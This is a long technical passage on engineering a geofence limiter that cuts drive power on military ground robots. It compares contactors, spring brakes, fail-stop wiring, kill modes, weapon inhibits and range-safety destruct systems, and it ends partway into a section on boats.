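**A contactor** is a heavy-duty relay. Current in a coil pulls two metal contacts together, and a spring pushes them apart when the current stops. The contacts' resistance produces heat in proportion to the square of the current through them. At 0.0003 ohms, they give off 3 watts at 100 amps and 27 watts at 300 amps, a current a robot might draw on a steep climb. When the contacts separate under load, an arc forms between them and can weld them together. A welded contactor can't cut power to the motors, so the limiter should measure the voltage on the motor side after each attempted cut.

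A transistor switch has no moving parts and acts faster than a mechanical one, but its resistance is usually higher. With a resistance of 0.002 ohms, it gives off 20 watts of heat at 100 amps and 180 watts at 300 amps, so it needs a large heat sink. Transistors also tend to fail in the conducting state.

**A torque-disable input** is a terminal on the motor controller that must receive a steady voltage for the controller to drive the motor. If the limiter removes the voltage, the controller's circuits block the pulses that turn the motor. This method adds almost no weight or heat, but it relies on the controller's hardware. In a controller for brushed motors, a transistor that fails in the conducting state can feed the motor full battery voltage even when the input has no voltage, so a robot with brushed motors also needs a contactor.

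Some research vehicles interrupt only the throttle command. *AutoRally: An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) describes a robot car in which a relay disconnects the throttle signal. The car has no emergency stop that disconnects the power, because one would not fit the car's limits on size, cost and power. On the off-road vehicle in *Demonstrating HOUND* (2023), a board between the main computer and the motors sets the motor command to zero if the remote control loses contact. The operator can configure the board to do the same if the vehicle leaves a geofence. Both methods stop the vehicle only if the motor controller responds correctly.

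On a vehicle with an engine, the limiter can shut off the ignition or the fuel. A petrol engine stops almost at once without a spark. A diesel engine doesn't use a spark, so a valve must close the fuel line, and the engine may keep running for a second or more. The emergency stop on Overbot, an entry in DARPA's Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, cuts the throttle, turns off the ignition and applies the brakes. Stopping the engine also stops the alternator, so the radio runs on the battery alone. Shutting off the engine is not enough to stop a hybrid, because the battery can still drive the motors.

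**A pyrotechnic cutter** uses a small explosive charge to sever the power cable. Geuther and colleagues chose one for NASA's 2020 drone flights after finding that relays that could carry the motor current would be large and heavy and might need a large heat sink. They wanted the whole interface between Safeguard and the motors to weigh less than 8 ounces. Each cutter weighed a few ounces, and a current of 1 amp at 5 volts fired it within a few microseconds.

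In the table, the cutter's weight and speed come from NASA. The other figures are rough values for a robot that draws a few hundred amps at most.

| Device | Added weight | Heat while driving | Time to act | Restoring drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contactor | About 0.5 kg | A few watts to tens of watts | 10–30 milliseconds | Close it again |
| Transistor switch | Up to a few kilograms with heat sink | Tens to hundreds of watts | Under 1 millisecond | Switch it on again |
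| Torque-disable input | A wire to each controller | Almost none | A few milliseconds | Restore the voltage |
| Ignition or fuel shut-off | A relay or a valve | A few watts | A fraction of a second to several seconds | Restart the engine |
| Pyrotechnic cutter | A few ounces | None | Microseconds | Replace the cutter and cable |

NASA's reasons for choosing the cutter mostly do not apply to a large ground robot, which can easily carry a contactor and shed its heat through a metal chassis. The cutter's greater speed also matters little, since a robot moving at 10 metres a second travels only 20 centimetres in the 20 milliseconds a contactor takes to open. After a cutter is used, the robot cannot move until someone brings spare parts, and a crew cannot test the cutter before departure without destroying it.

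A contactor combined with the torque-disable input suits an electric ground robot best. The limiter first removes the voltage from the torque-disable input, so the motor current falls. About 50 milliseconds later it opens the contactor, which then has little current to interrupt and is less likely to weld. The limiter must open the contactor even if removing the voltage has had no effect.

### Brakes that engage when power is lost

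A robot without power still rolls, so the power cut should also apply the brakes. In the usual design, a spring presses a brake disc against a plate, and an electromagnet pulls the spring back while the robot drives. When the current stops, the spring clamps the disc. This requires no braking command, and the brake holds a parked robot on a slope without using energy.

The brakes' electromagnets must take their current from the motor side of the cut. If a builder connects them to the service branch, the brakes stay released after the cut and the robot coasts. The electromagnets also use power the whole time the robot is driving. Four brakes at 20 watts each would use 80 watts, four times as much as the radio and sensors in the endurance example below.

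*OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a research vehicle whose original electromagnetic brake engages when the main drive motor loses power. The experimenter holds a trigger, and letting go of it makes a relay cut that power without involving any software. A second, software-based stop allows a gentler shutdown when the computers still work.

A motor can also act as a brake if a switch connects its terminals together, because the current it generates then resists its rotation. This needs no springs, but the braking force fades as the robot slows, so it cannot hold the robot still on a hill.

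Hard braking has its own danger. Avular's *Emergency stop controller*, part of the manual for a wheeled robot called Origin One, warns that a payload with a high centre of mass could tip the robot over during an emergency stop. On level ground, a robot starts to tip forwards when its deceleration exceeds

a = g × d / h

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the horizontal distance from the front axle back to the centre of mass, and h is the height of the centre of mass. With d at 0.4 metres and h at 0.8 metres, the limit is 4.9 m/s², so the robot can safely brake at the 4 m/s² assumed earlier. If the crew stacks crates until h reaches 1.1 metres, the limit falls to 3.6 m/s², and braking at 4 m/s² tips the robot over. Weaker brakes would avoid this but would require a wider margin inside the authorised box.

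A brake that sticks open can leave only one side braking, which may make the robot swerve as it stops. Spring brakes also lock the wheels when the battery is flat, so the crew needs a hand lever to release them before towing the robot.

The US Army's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 2-2-540 Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008) requires vehicles under test to carry a backup emergency stop with its own power supply, separate from all the onboard computers. A failsafe mechanical device must apply the brakes. The procedure covers stops that an observer commands, not automatic stops at a boundary.

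### NASA's real power cuts in 2020

Safeguard cut a drone's motor power in the air during two of the 48 flights that Geuther and colleagues made. The team chose to cut power only to the motors so that the autopilot could keep recording as the aircraft fell.

Before fitting the cutter to the drone's motor cable, the team made eight flights that set off the termination signal. In six of them the signal only lit a lamp, and in the other two it fired the cutter, which cut a wire that was not connected to the drone's power.

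The first cut happened during a real loss of control. A six-rotor Tarot X6 was supposed to fly a search pattern and then head for the south-west boundary. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone surged upwards, entered an emergency landing mode, and descended without holding its position. An 8-knot wind carried it west towards a different part of the boundary. Safeguard cut the motor power while the safety pilot was trying to regain control, and the drone fell inside the boundary.

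The second cut went as planned. An eight-rotor DJI S1000 finished its search pattern and flew towards the boundary, where Safeguard cut the power. The drone fell into a net the team had placed using data from the first fall.

| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Height at the cut | 39.2 m | 28.5 m |
| Speed over the ground | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Horizontal distance travelled | About 18 m | About 15 m |
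| Distance beyond the simple prediction | 6.1 m | 3.1 m |

The simple prediction treats the drone as a thrown object, with no wind, air resistance or lift from propellers that are still slowing down. The predicted distance was about 12 metres for each aircraft. The Tarot travelled about 50% farther than predicted and the S1000 about 25% farther. The Tarot's total is partly an estimate, because its recording ended before the aircraft reached the ground.

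For these flights, the team tried to allow for wind by adding a burst of acceleration to Safeguard's calculation. They set the horizontal part to 2 m/s² for the Tarot, which was too low, as 4 m/s² would have matched its fall. For the S1000 they set it to 4 m/s², which was too high, as 2 m/s² would have matched. Both drones still landed inside the boundary.

The team then replaced it with a fixed allowance for wind. From the two falls, they estimated about 0.57 metres of extra drift per knot of wind, or 8.6 metres at 15 knots, the strongest wind the planned competition would allow, and rounded this up to 10 metres. In computer simulations with varied wind and drag, the longest fall was 22.5 metres, compared with a simple prediction of 12.4, so the 10-metre allowance leaves no margin in the worst simulated case. They recommended further flights with the new settings, but the competition was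 postponed.

Two cuts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and distances in free fall don't indicate how far a tracked vehicle would travel on mud. The flights do demonstrate the whole chain from measuring a position to severing a cable, once during an unplanned fault.

Safeguard lost its latest data when the Tarot crashed because the impact cut its power before the data could be written from temporary memory to a file. A ground robot's limiter should immediately save data from the seconds around a stop to permanent memory, or send it over the radio, because investigators will want that data most.

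### Fail-stop and fail-run

The limiter can fail too, and its wiring determines whether the robot then stops or keeps driving. With fail-stop wiring, the limiter supplies the current that keeps the contactor closed. If its battery dies or a shell fragment cuts its cable, the current stops, the spring opens the contactor, and the robot halts. With fail-run wiring, the contactor stays closed without current and the limiter must supply current to open it, so if the limiter fails, the robot keeps driving and can cross the boundary.

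The Army's kill switch was designed to be fail-run because Marshall and Everson did not want a faulty part in the safety system to bring down a working drone. The kill switch can therefore fail without affecting the flight, so the operator has to watch the heartbeat lights. Watching the lights works on a test range, but a military robot may be out of radio contact when its limiter fails.

NASA's arrangement protected against some faults but not others. Safeguard kept a relay closed during normal flight and opened it to order a cut, so a broken signal wire should have had the same effect. But the cutter needed current to fire, and if the box that supplied the current had lost power, the cutter could not have cut the cable. Any pyrotechnic cutter has this fail-run weakness.

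Fail-stop wiring can halt many robots that are driving normally for each unguarded runaway it prevents. Suppose the limiter loses power on one mission in 1,000 and the driving system runs away on one mission in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in a million missions, so fail-stop wiring would halt 1,000 robots for each unguarded runaway it prevented. If one limiter failure in 20 comes with a runaway, perhaps because the same blast damages both computers, the figure drops to 20.

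The choice therefore depends on how often the two fail together, which nobody appears to have measured. As with other wrong stops, it also depends on what the robot carries. The limiter's own battery reduces the number of power failures, so fail-stop causes fewer wrong stops.

Even with fail-stop wiring, welded contacts or a transistor stuck in the conducting state will keep the motors live after the limiter has lost power. Two contactors in series reduce this risk because either can break the circuit.

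Many emergency stops also halt the vehicle when the control link fails. Athena's remote stop activates if it receives nothing for 300 milliseconds. ARA's *Leverage the reliability and safety provided by Otonos* advertises an emergency stop for robotic vehicles that activates if its radio link breaks or the device is damaged. Stopping when the link fails is sensible on a test range, but in battle an enemy could halt the robot by jamming the radio. The limiter checks the boundary without using the link, so it can stop the robot when the limiter itself fails and still let the robot drive through a radio outage.

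### How long the radio lasts

After a stop, the reserve battery's energy divided by the power of the remaining equipment gives the time in hours. Suppose the radio takes 10 watts, a camera 5, and the limiter, its receiver and the other electronics 5. A reserve of 500 watt-hours then lasts

500 Wh / 20 W = 25 hours

If the battery stores 150 watt-hours per kilogram, the reserve would weigh about 3.3 kilograms. If cold reduces its capacity to 70 per cent and the voltage converter wastes a tenth of what remains, the reserve can power the radio for a little under 16 hours.

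Leaving on an autonomy computer that draws 100 watts would raise the load to 120 watts and cut the 25 hours to about four. The limiter should switch that computer off after the stop, or at least after a set time, unless the operator needs it to process the pictures.

To last longer, the equipment can sleep for nine minutes in every ten. If the sleeping load is 2 watts, the average is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 watts, and the same 500 watt-hours last about five and a half days. The radio also transmits less, which makes the robot harder for an enemy to find. But an operator may have to wait up to nine minutes to see who is approaching the robot, so continuous power makes more sense for the first hours.

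The drive motors must not be able to drain the reserve that powers the radio. Athena has two battery boxes of 210 watt-hours each, which together could run a 20-watt load for 21 hours when full. If the robot stopped with 30 per cent of its charge left, the remaining 126 watt-hours would run that load for about six hours. A robot without a separate reserve could stop driving at a set charge level, which would reduce its range.

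### Tests on ground robots and boats

No published test appears to have used a separate device with satellite positioning to cut the drive power of a ground robot or a boat while leaving its radio on. Several projects have tested or built parts of such a system.

Fabian and colleagues toggled Athena's remote emergency stop 1,000 times in each of five settings and measured the delay until the board restored motor power. They timed the restoration of power because the voltage takes time to fade after a cut. The delay averaged 8 milliseconds with a clear view at 12 metres and 33 milliseconds through a stone wall. With only the slower long-range radio, it averaged 249 milliseconds, and the longest delay was 268 milliseconds. The test measured the delay from the radio and the switch, not how far the robot moved before it stopped.

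*Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) measured stopping distances. The team drove automated guided vehicles towards a virtual line and required them to stop no more than 30 centimetres past it. The vehicles used short-range radio positioning instead of satellites, and the team tested each of nine configurations 50 times. Only two configurations met the limit every time. One exceeded it once, and the other six exceeded it repeatedly. Even 50 successes out of 50 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. If geofenced vehicles overshoot this often in a controlled test, an army cannot assume that a limiter will stop a heavy robot in time on rough ground.

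Carnegie Mellon University's robotics engineering centre (NREC) developed a system more like the limiter. NREC's *Safety for UGVs* describes a Safety Monitor that works independently of an uncrewed ground vehicle's other systems and stops or slows the vehicle if it breaks a safety rule. It was first used on a vehicle called the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator. Moog's *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated and Autonomous Ground Vehicles* advertises a safety computer with satellite positioning, a geofence and its own power conditioning. Both descriptions come from the developers and can't replace measurements of actual stops.

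Other designs keep the vehicle under power while they bring it to safety. *Intelligent Emergency Stop System for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Thompson, 2025) uses a cheap backup processor to steer the vehicle along a smooth path away from a collision. *PCARNN-DCBF* recommends steering only where there is enough room to the side, and braking to a controlled stop after a critical system failure.

There is a strong case for testing on the ground. The 2008 US Army procedure notes that uncrewed ground vehicles have historically had "a high incidence of uncontrolled movement" because of radio interference, mechanical failures and software design, though it gives no counts. It recommends testing in stages. Engineers first run the vehicle on jack stands, with its wheels off the ground, and weaken the radio signal to see whether the wheels turn without a command. They move to a course only once they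 are reasonably confident that the vehicle will not drive off. A limiter could go through the same stages, with false positions and a dead limiter battery added to the faults.

There is even less evidence for boats. *Development of a Multi-Level Emergency Stop System for Unmanned Vehicles* (2006), a Virginia Tech thesis, presents an add-on emergency stop for ground, air and surface vehicles. Three switches on a handheld transmitter open or close contacts on the vehicle, and the user decides what each contact controls, so one contact could cut propulsion while the radio stays powered. *An Aerial Transport System in Marine GNSS-Denied Environment* (2024) describes a relay that switches off a motor on an aerial drone, rather than a boat, if the drone passes its virtual geofence at sea.

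A boat also has no brakes to hold it in place. With its engine off in a one-knot current, it drifts about 1.9 kilometres in an hour, and wind can add to that. Cutting propulsion would therefore not keep it inside a hard boundary for long unless the limiter could also drop an anchor.

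## Ways of stopping a robot compared by what the operator keeps

Cutting propulsion leaves a boat adrift, brings down an aircraft, and can leave a stopped vehicle with a loaded, working gun. A designer has to compare it with the alternatives to decide whether it suits a particular robot. A kill mode is a way of disabling a robot, defined by which functions it removes and whether anyone can restore them.

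### Seven kill modes

Total power-off disconnects every circuit on the robot from its batteries and stops any engine. Mobility cut-off, which the limiter uses, removes only drive power. In a controlled stop with power kept, a working computer brakes the robot and holds it still while the motors stay powered. Steering the robot back into the authorised box disables nothing, but is included here because a designer can choose it instead of a stop.

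Cutting the control link stops the operator from sending commands or receiving pictures, and the robot then does whatever its builders programmed it to do when the link is lost. A weapon inhibit prevents the robot from firing but still lets it drive. Destroying the robot, usually with explosives, disables it permanently.

| Kill mode | Movement | Radio | Position reports | Cameras | Weapon | Restart |
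|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total power-off | Ends, if brakes hold | Lost | Lost | Lost | No power to fire, but may stay loaded with its safety off | By hand, or through a separately powered radio |
| Mobility cut-off | Ends, if brakes hold | Kept | Kept | Kept | Can still fire | By radio or by hand |
| Controlled stop, power kept | Ends, but the computer can resume it | Kept | Kept | Kept | Can still fire | Immediate |
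| Steering back | Continues inside the box | Kept | Kept | Kept | Can still fire | Not needed |
| Cutting the control link | Depends on the programming | Cut off from the operator | Do not reach the operator | Pictures do not reach the operator | Depends on the programming | When the link returns |
| Weapon inhibit | Continues | Kept | Kept | Kept | Cannot fire | Operator re-arms the weapon |
| Destruction | Ends, though debris may travel | Lost | Lost | Lost | Usually wrecked, but live ammunition may remain | Impossible |

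### Factory stop categories

Engineers who build factory machines already classify stops by what happens to the power. The European standard EN 60204-1 and the American standard NFPA 79 use the same three categories. Schneider Electric describes category 0 as "stopping by immediate removal of power to the machine actuators", which are the parts that produce movement. In category 1, the machine brakes under power, which is removed once it has stopped. In category 2, the machine also brakes under power, but the power stays on afterwards.

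Mobility cut-off is a category 0 stop. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* notes that motion continues after such a stop until friction overcomes inertia. This is why a robot without brakes needs wide margins. According to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, category 0 also requires a reset before the machine runs again and non-retentive relays, which open when their control current stops. The fail-stop contactor described in the previous section opens in the same way.

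A category 2 stop is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the industrial sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for stopping a machine in a dangerous situation and reserves it for changes of operating mode. The restriction makes sense for a runaway robot too, because a computer that can brake the robot can also start it again, and may have caused the runaway.

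Category 1 lets a working computer stop the robot smoothly before the power is cut. According to Automation World, NFPA 79 has allowed Category 1 emergency stops only since a revision in 2002. But if the computer fails to stop the robot, the robot keeps moving during the delay. In the earlier example, a robot with brakes moving at 10 metres a second needed a margin of 27 metres. If the limiter allowed the autonomy computer two more seconds before cutting the power, and a fault kept the throttle open throughout, the margin would grow to about 67 metres. In the 200-metre box, that would leave a usable square only 67 metres across. The warning boundary already gives the autonomy computer a chance to stop the robot smoothly, so the limiter should cut the power without delay at the stop boundary.

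The categories cover only power to moving parts, so they do not specify whether a radio or camera should stay on. On an armed robot, the motors that aim the gun are also actuators, so applying category 0 to the whole machine would cut power to them as well as to the drive.

### Pause and disable in robot competitions

DARPA's competitions for driverless vehicles needed stops that an official could reverse. An April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* set out a race from Los Angeles to Las Vegas. Each team received a data file that listed waypoints and how far to either side its vehicle could go. DARPA would immediately stop and disqualify any vehicle that crossed the edge of this corridor. The corridor worked much like an authorised box, but officials watched the vehicles and sent the stop commands.

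The rules also covered a race that could not finish in one day. DARPA would stop and shut down all the vehicles at once, record where each one stood, and restart them from there the next morning.

At the 2007 Urban Challenge, a later DARPA race on a network of roads, eleven robots drove among cars with human drivers. An official in a chase car followed each robot and could send it one of two radio commands. "Pause" halted the robot until the official released it, which kept the race moving after a minor problem. "Disable" was for extreme cases. It shut off the engine, and the team then had to go out and recover the robot. Disable resembles a mobility cut-off, while pause could be any stop that allows a quick restart.

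*Concept & Rules* (2025), the draft rules for the 2026 European Land Robot Trial (ELROB), combines features of both commands in one emergency stop. The stop must halt the vehicle immediately, hold it with brakes even on a slope, and stay in force until someone deliberately releases it. The vehicle must then be ready to move again promptly, because officials may stop it many times in one trial. The rules do not specify whether the motors lose power, so a category 0, 1 or 2 stop could meet them.

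A latch can fail in ways that matter for a limiter. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes a radio receiver that teams in an underground robot competition had to fit to every robot heavier than half a kilogram. It was the second of three emergency-stop layers, between the team's own wireless stop and the buttons on the robot. When the receiver picked up a stop signal, it raised the voltage on one pin and held it high, and the robot had to halt within 30 seconds.

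The receiver took its power from the robot, and a low voltage on the pin meant normal operation, so a receiver without power could not order a stop. Switching the robot off and on again also cleared any stop in force. This was tolerable on a closed course, where the purpose of the stop was to let staff enter safely after a run. A limiter should keep its stop order in permanent memory so that a brief loss of power does not release the robot. The 30-second allowance would also be far too long for a limiter, since a robot moving at 10 metres a second covers 300 metres in that time.

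### What the operator gains from a live radio

A live radio lets the operator confirm that the robot has stopped. The drone kill switch that Marshall and Everson tested sent a message confirming only that the switch had acted, so the rotors could still be turning. A ground robot can send better evidence, including motor-side voltage, wheel count and satellite speed. If the motor voltage is zero but the position keeps changing, the robot is rolling downhill or being towed.

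The cameras also help a recovery crew prepare. If the pictures show that the robot is on fire or that one track is hanging over a ditch, the crew can bring the right equipment or stay away.

The radio also helps people find the machine. Suppose a robot reports its position once a minute and loses all power just before its next report. At 10 metres a second, it could be 600 metres from its last known position, so the crew would have to search more than a square kilometre. With a live radio and a good satellite position, they could drive to within 5 metres of it. A live radio has a smaller advantage if the robot reports every second, because its last position is at most about 10 metres out of date, plus the stopping distance, but the advantage is large again if someone tows the robot away.

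If the robot is armed, the operator can order the weapon's safety on and use the camera to check where the barrel is pointing before anyone approaches. If the stop was a mistake, the operator can also restart the robot without sending anyone, provided the rules on who may restart it allow this.

All these benefits disappear while jamming blocks the link. A mobility cut-off then leaves the operator no better off than total power-off, except that the robot can resume reporting when the jamming ends.

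### What a live radio costs

An enemy with direction-finding equipment can locate a robot that transmits, and the risk depends on how much it sends. A position report might take a tenth of a second, so a robot that sends one a minute transmits for less than 0.2 per cent of the time, while a robot that streams video transmits almost continuously. After a stop, the robot could send one position report and a few still pictures, then only receive until the operator calls it. If the robot is controlled through an intact fibre-optic cable, it does not need to transmit by radio.

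Radio silence protects the robot less where enemy drones can already see it, as they can near the Ukrainian front. A position report also helps the robot's own side recover it before the enemy does. Brief transmissions are therefore usually worth the risk. Continuous video is worth the risk mainly while people are close to the robot or the operator is deciding whether to restart it.

If a robot is captured, the operator may lose sensitive information as well as the machine. Marshall and Everson name recovery by unauthorised people as a possible security concern when a drone leaves its test area. A captured military robot may contain recorded video, maps, radio keys and the coordinates of its authorised box, which could reveal where a unit planned to move. If its radio is still connected, the captor might also be able to listen to the network or send false reports.

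Total power-off protects data only partially, because it clears keys held in temporary memory but not files on a disk. With a mobility cut-off, the operator can order the robot to erase both if the link works. A timer could erase them automatically after, say, an hour without a valid message, but the operator might then be unable to reconnect after a long period of jamming.

Separate keys limit the damage from one captured robot. In DARPA's underground competition, each team had its own encryption key so that a stray signal could not stop another team's robots. An army could give every robot its own key and block that key if the robot is captured. Digitally signed boxes also help, because the limiter holds only a key for checking signatures, which a captor cannot use to sign a false box for another robot.

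### Steering back into the box

A robot that steers back can continue its mission, and it does not become an obstacle or a stationary target. *PCARNN-DCBF* describes one way to do this. The system measures the vehicle's distance from the boundary (positive inside, negative outside) and predicts where the vehicle will be a short time later. If the predicted distance is too small, the system looks for the steering and drive force that would keep the vehicle inside while staying as close as possible to what the driver or planner commanded. *PCARNN-DCBF* reports tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, on models of electric and combustion vehicles.

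Whether steering needs less room than braking depends on the angle at which the robot approaches the edge. Let v be its speed, a the greatest acceleration its tyres or tracks can provide in any direction, and θ the angle between its path and the edge. Leaving out the delay and the position error, the room needed between robot and edge is

braking: v² sin θ / (2a)

turning parallel to the edge: v² (1 − cos θ) / a

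At 10 metres a second, with a = 4 m/s², this gives:

| Angle to the edge | Room needed to brake | Room needed to turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.2 m | 0.4 m |
| 30° | 6.3 m | 3.3 m |
| 53° | 10 m | 10 m |
| 90° | 12.5 m | 25 m |

Steering is better than braking when a robot drifts gently towards the side of a long corridor, and braking is better when it drives almost straight at the edge. On a real track, however, a robot that steers away from the edge may hit a tree or a soldier. A limiter has no cameras and cannot check the new path, so steering is a task for the autonomy computer or a separate backup controller.

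A faulty planner may also turn towards the edge again as soon as the correction ends. The robot could then weave along the boundary until its battery ran out, while the operator saw only a series of warnings. Limiting the number of corrections would prevent this. For example, the limiter could cut drive power after the third correction in a minute, wherever the robot was.

### Cutting the control link

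Breaking the link does little against a runaway caused by the autonomy computer, which does not need the operator's commands to keep driving. It helps only when those commands are the problem, such as when a handset has jammed at full throttle or an enemy has taken over the link. Even then, the robot may not stop, because its builders may have programmed it to return to base or continue along its waypoints.

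*GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (Azeem, Tareen and Ullah, 2026) reports 20 attempts to break a small drone's control link from outside. In one trial, the drone was flying and landed after losing the link. In another, it was on the ground, and the link broke but the "wings did not respond". The paper gives a success rate of 95 per cent, but it describes the one exception as a run with the transmitter switched off, which is a control rather than a failure. The rate also measures how often the link broke, not how often the drone stopped safely.

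An army that cuts the link to its own robot loses the robot's images and position, and can no longer send it a better command. Cutting the link therefore makes sense only as a last resort against hijacking, and only if the robot is known to be programmed to stop when it loses the link.

### A separate cut-off for the weapon

An operator may need to stop a robot from driving but still let it fire, for example while it guards a wounded soldier. The operator may also need to stop it from firing but still let it drive, for example while it withdraws through a village. A single switch that stops both functions together cannot do either.

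*Robot deployed weapon system and safing method* (Morin, Deguire and colleagues, 2011) describes a tracked robot that carries an M249 light machine gun and has two radio links. Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts robot maker, filed the patent in 2007 and stated in it that the military had not yet deployed such a system, mainly because of safety concerns.

The first link connects the robot to the operator's main control unit, which drives the robot and fires the gun. To fire, the operator must turn a key, then flip a covered switch, then press up a covered fire switch. In automatic mode, each use of the fire switch produces at most 2.2 seconds of fire. The control unit also sends a periodic message. If the message stops arriving, or the operator presses the stop switch, a small motor-driven fork pushes the gun's safety button. After a missed message, the robot also cuts power to the firing circuit.

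The second link connects a handheld unit to a weapon interrupt module on the robot. The handheld unit has its own power source, uses a different radio protocol, and has a longer range than the main control unit, which reaches up to 800 metres in line of sight. The operator can therefore still disable the gun if the main control unit or the robot's computer fails. The module also opens its relay if it stops receiving periodic messages from the handheld unit.

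Despite its name, the weapon interrupt module normally cuts all power to the robot. Its relay disconnects the battery from the robot's circuits, so the tracks, cameras and main radio stop along with the gun. Morin and colleagues note that the fork then usually stays where it was. If the gun's safety was off, it will still be off when a recovery crew arrives, and the gun may be loaded. The patent allows for a version in which the second link also engages the safety. Another remedy would be a spring that engages the safety when the power fails, like the spring brakes on the wheels.

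The design also has a switch on the main control unit that turns off the motorised gun mount while the operator continues to drive. This is closer to a pure weapon inhibit, but it relies on the first link. A robot with a limiter should have a cut-off as independent as the second link and as narrow in effect as this switch. A separate radio module would open a relay in the firing circuit and engage the safety, without affecting the drive, cameras or main radio. The patent gives no failure rates, so an army would have to test how reliable each part is.

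#### Should a boundary stop also disarm the robot?

A fault that drives a robot towards its boundary may also affect how it identifies targets. If its position estimate is wrong, for example, it may place a target in the wrong field. This is a good reason for the limiter to inhibit the weapon whenever it stops the robot at a boundary. The operator can then check the cameras and re-arm the weapon if the robot needs to defend itself.

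It is harder to decide whether the gun should still work when the robot stops because it has lost its satellite position. If the limiter disarmed the robot in that case too, an enemy with a satellite jammer could both halt the robot and disable its gun. The gun could instead stay available as long as its own two radio links work and a person approves each shot. If either link fails, the patent's rule applies and the gun cannot fire. An enemy could still disable the gun by jamming those links, but a gun that fires without control would be more dangerous.

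Robots that carry explosives need a different kind of inhibit. A relay can keep current from the detonator, but a damaged wire or a fire might still set the detonator off. A mechanical barrier between the detonator and the main charge gives more protection. Rocket engineers use a safe-and-arm device to disable the explosives in destruct systems when nobody intends to use them.

### Destroying the vehicle

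A rocket that has left its course cannot be halted in place until a crew reaches it. Launch sites therefore draw destruct lines around the area where debris is allowed to fall. An officer watches a continuously updated estimate of where the rocket would land if its thrust ended, and sends a destruct command if that point is about to cross a line. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, explosive charges usually cut open the tanks. A solid-fuel motor cannot be switched off, so the charges split its casing to end the thrust.

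Range safety has moved from a person with a radio to an independent on-board device, and a limiter would bring the same change to robots. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that ground staff have three to five seconds to abort a launch, including about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. NASA and the Florida company Sagrad therefore built a unit that carries its own flight limits, compares them with sensor data and ends the flight itself. The work took four years instead of the expected one, and included hundreds of mandatory tests and several test flights. A limiter would probably need a similar effort before an army could rely on it near civilians.

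Rocket flights also show the main ways such a device can go wrong. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in 2023, the vehicle did not break up until about 40 seconds after the destruct charges fired. On the first flight of the Japanese rocket KAIROS in 2024, the on-board system destroyed the rocket within seconds of lift-off because its speed and thrust were lower than planned. In 2018, an Ariane 5 strayed towards the town of Kourou in French Guiana, and officials let it continue because they judged that debris from a destruct command could hit the town. The rocket placed its satellites in the wrong orbit but harmed nobody. Under a fixed rule to destroy every stray rocket, debris might have hit people in the town.

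Russia instead uses a mobility cut-off for errant rockets. Controllers or the rocket's computer shut down the engines, and the rocket falls intact, which is acceptable because the launch sites are remote.

The case for destruction is much weaker for a ground robot, since the vehicle can stop where it is. An explosion could kill people nearby and set off the robot's load, and it would destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Destruction might still be useful for keeping a robot's secrets from an enemy who captures it. North Korea appears to have blown up a spent rocket stage in 2023 so that nobody could recover and study it. But an explosive charge also endangers anyone who approaches the robot, including its recovery crew, who would need a reliable way to disarm it first. Erasing the robot's keys and files protects most of the secrets without that danger.

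### Five hard cases

#### A robot halted on a road

A limiter with correct settings stops a robot a little inside the hard boundary. In the example with brakes at 10 metres a second, a robot driving straight at the edge would stop between 5 and 9 metres short of it, depending on whether it accelerated during the delay. If a road runs through that strip, the limiter will tend to leave robots on the road. Whoever draws the box should end it before the road or well beyond it.

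A stopped robot is most dangerous to drivers at night. A driver travelling at 20 metres a second who needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² takes about 63 metres to stop, but dipped headlights may not reveal an unlit robot until it is 50 metres away. ELROB requires flashing amber lights visible from every direction that run whenever the vehicle is switched on. Total power-off would turn such lights off, while a mobility cut-off would leave them working. Near the enemy, the operator would probably keep them off and warn friendly drivers by radio instead.

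Someone then has to move the robot. ELROB requires towing points on vehicles over 75 kilograms, or hoist points if towing is impossible, and a way to let the wheels or tracks turn freely. Overbot, the race vehicle described earlier, had a manual mode that let a person release the brakes and drive without the computers controlling the throttle. A similar mode would let a crew move a stopped robot off a road without restarting the software that caused the problem.

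#### Under fire with a casualty aboard

When a robot is carrying a casualty, stopping may be more dangerous than leaving the geofenced area. If the autonomy computer still works, steering back is the best response because the robot keeps moving. If that computer has failed, the limiter will cut the drive, and the casualty's chances will depend largely on which of the robot's systems still have power.

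With a mobility cut-off, an authorised person could restore the drive and steer the robot by remote control, provided the robot has a route for those commands that bypasses the failed autonomy computer. The radio could also carry a voice link to the casualty. With total power-off, somebody has to reach the robot on foot. A stretcher party moving at 1 metre a second would need more than eight minutes to carry the casualty 500 metres to cover.

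If jamming blocks the link, the operator cannot restore the drive. A larger geofence for evacuation missions reduces the number of stops, but lets a runaway robot travel farther before it is cut off.

#### On a slope

In a controlled stop with power kept, the motors can hold a robot on a hill, but this heats them, and the robot rolls if the battery or controller fails. Spring brakes avoid both problems, so a robot that has them is safer on a slope with either total power-off or a mobility cut-off. Without spring brakes, a controlled stop may be the only mode that holds the robot. In that case, the limiter should not cut motor power until the robot reaches level ground.

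Steering back can roll a robot over. A robot that crosses a hillside and turns uphill tips over towards the downhill side when its sideways acceleration exceeds

a = g × (d − hs) / (h + ds)

Here d is half the distance between the robot's left and right wheels, h is the height of its centre of mass, s is the slope as a fraction, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With d at 0.4 metres and h at 0.8 metres, the limit is 4.9 m/s² on level ground but only 2.7 m/s² on a 20 per cent slope. At 10 metres a second, the radius of the tightest safe turn grows from about 20 metres to about 37 metres, so a turn that is safe on a flat field could tip the robot over on a hillside.

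#### A boat adrift near others

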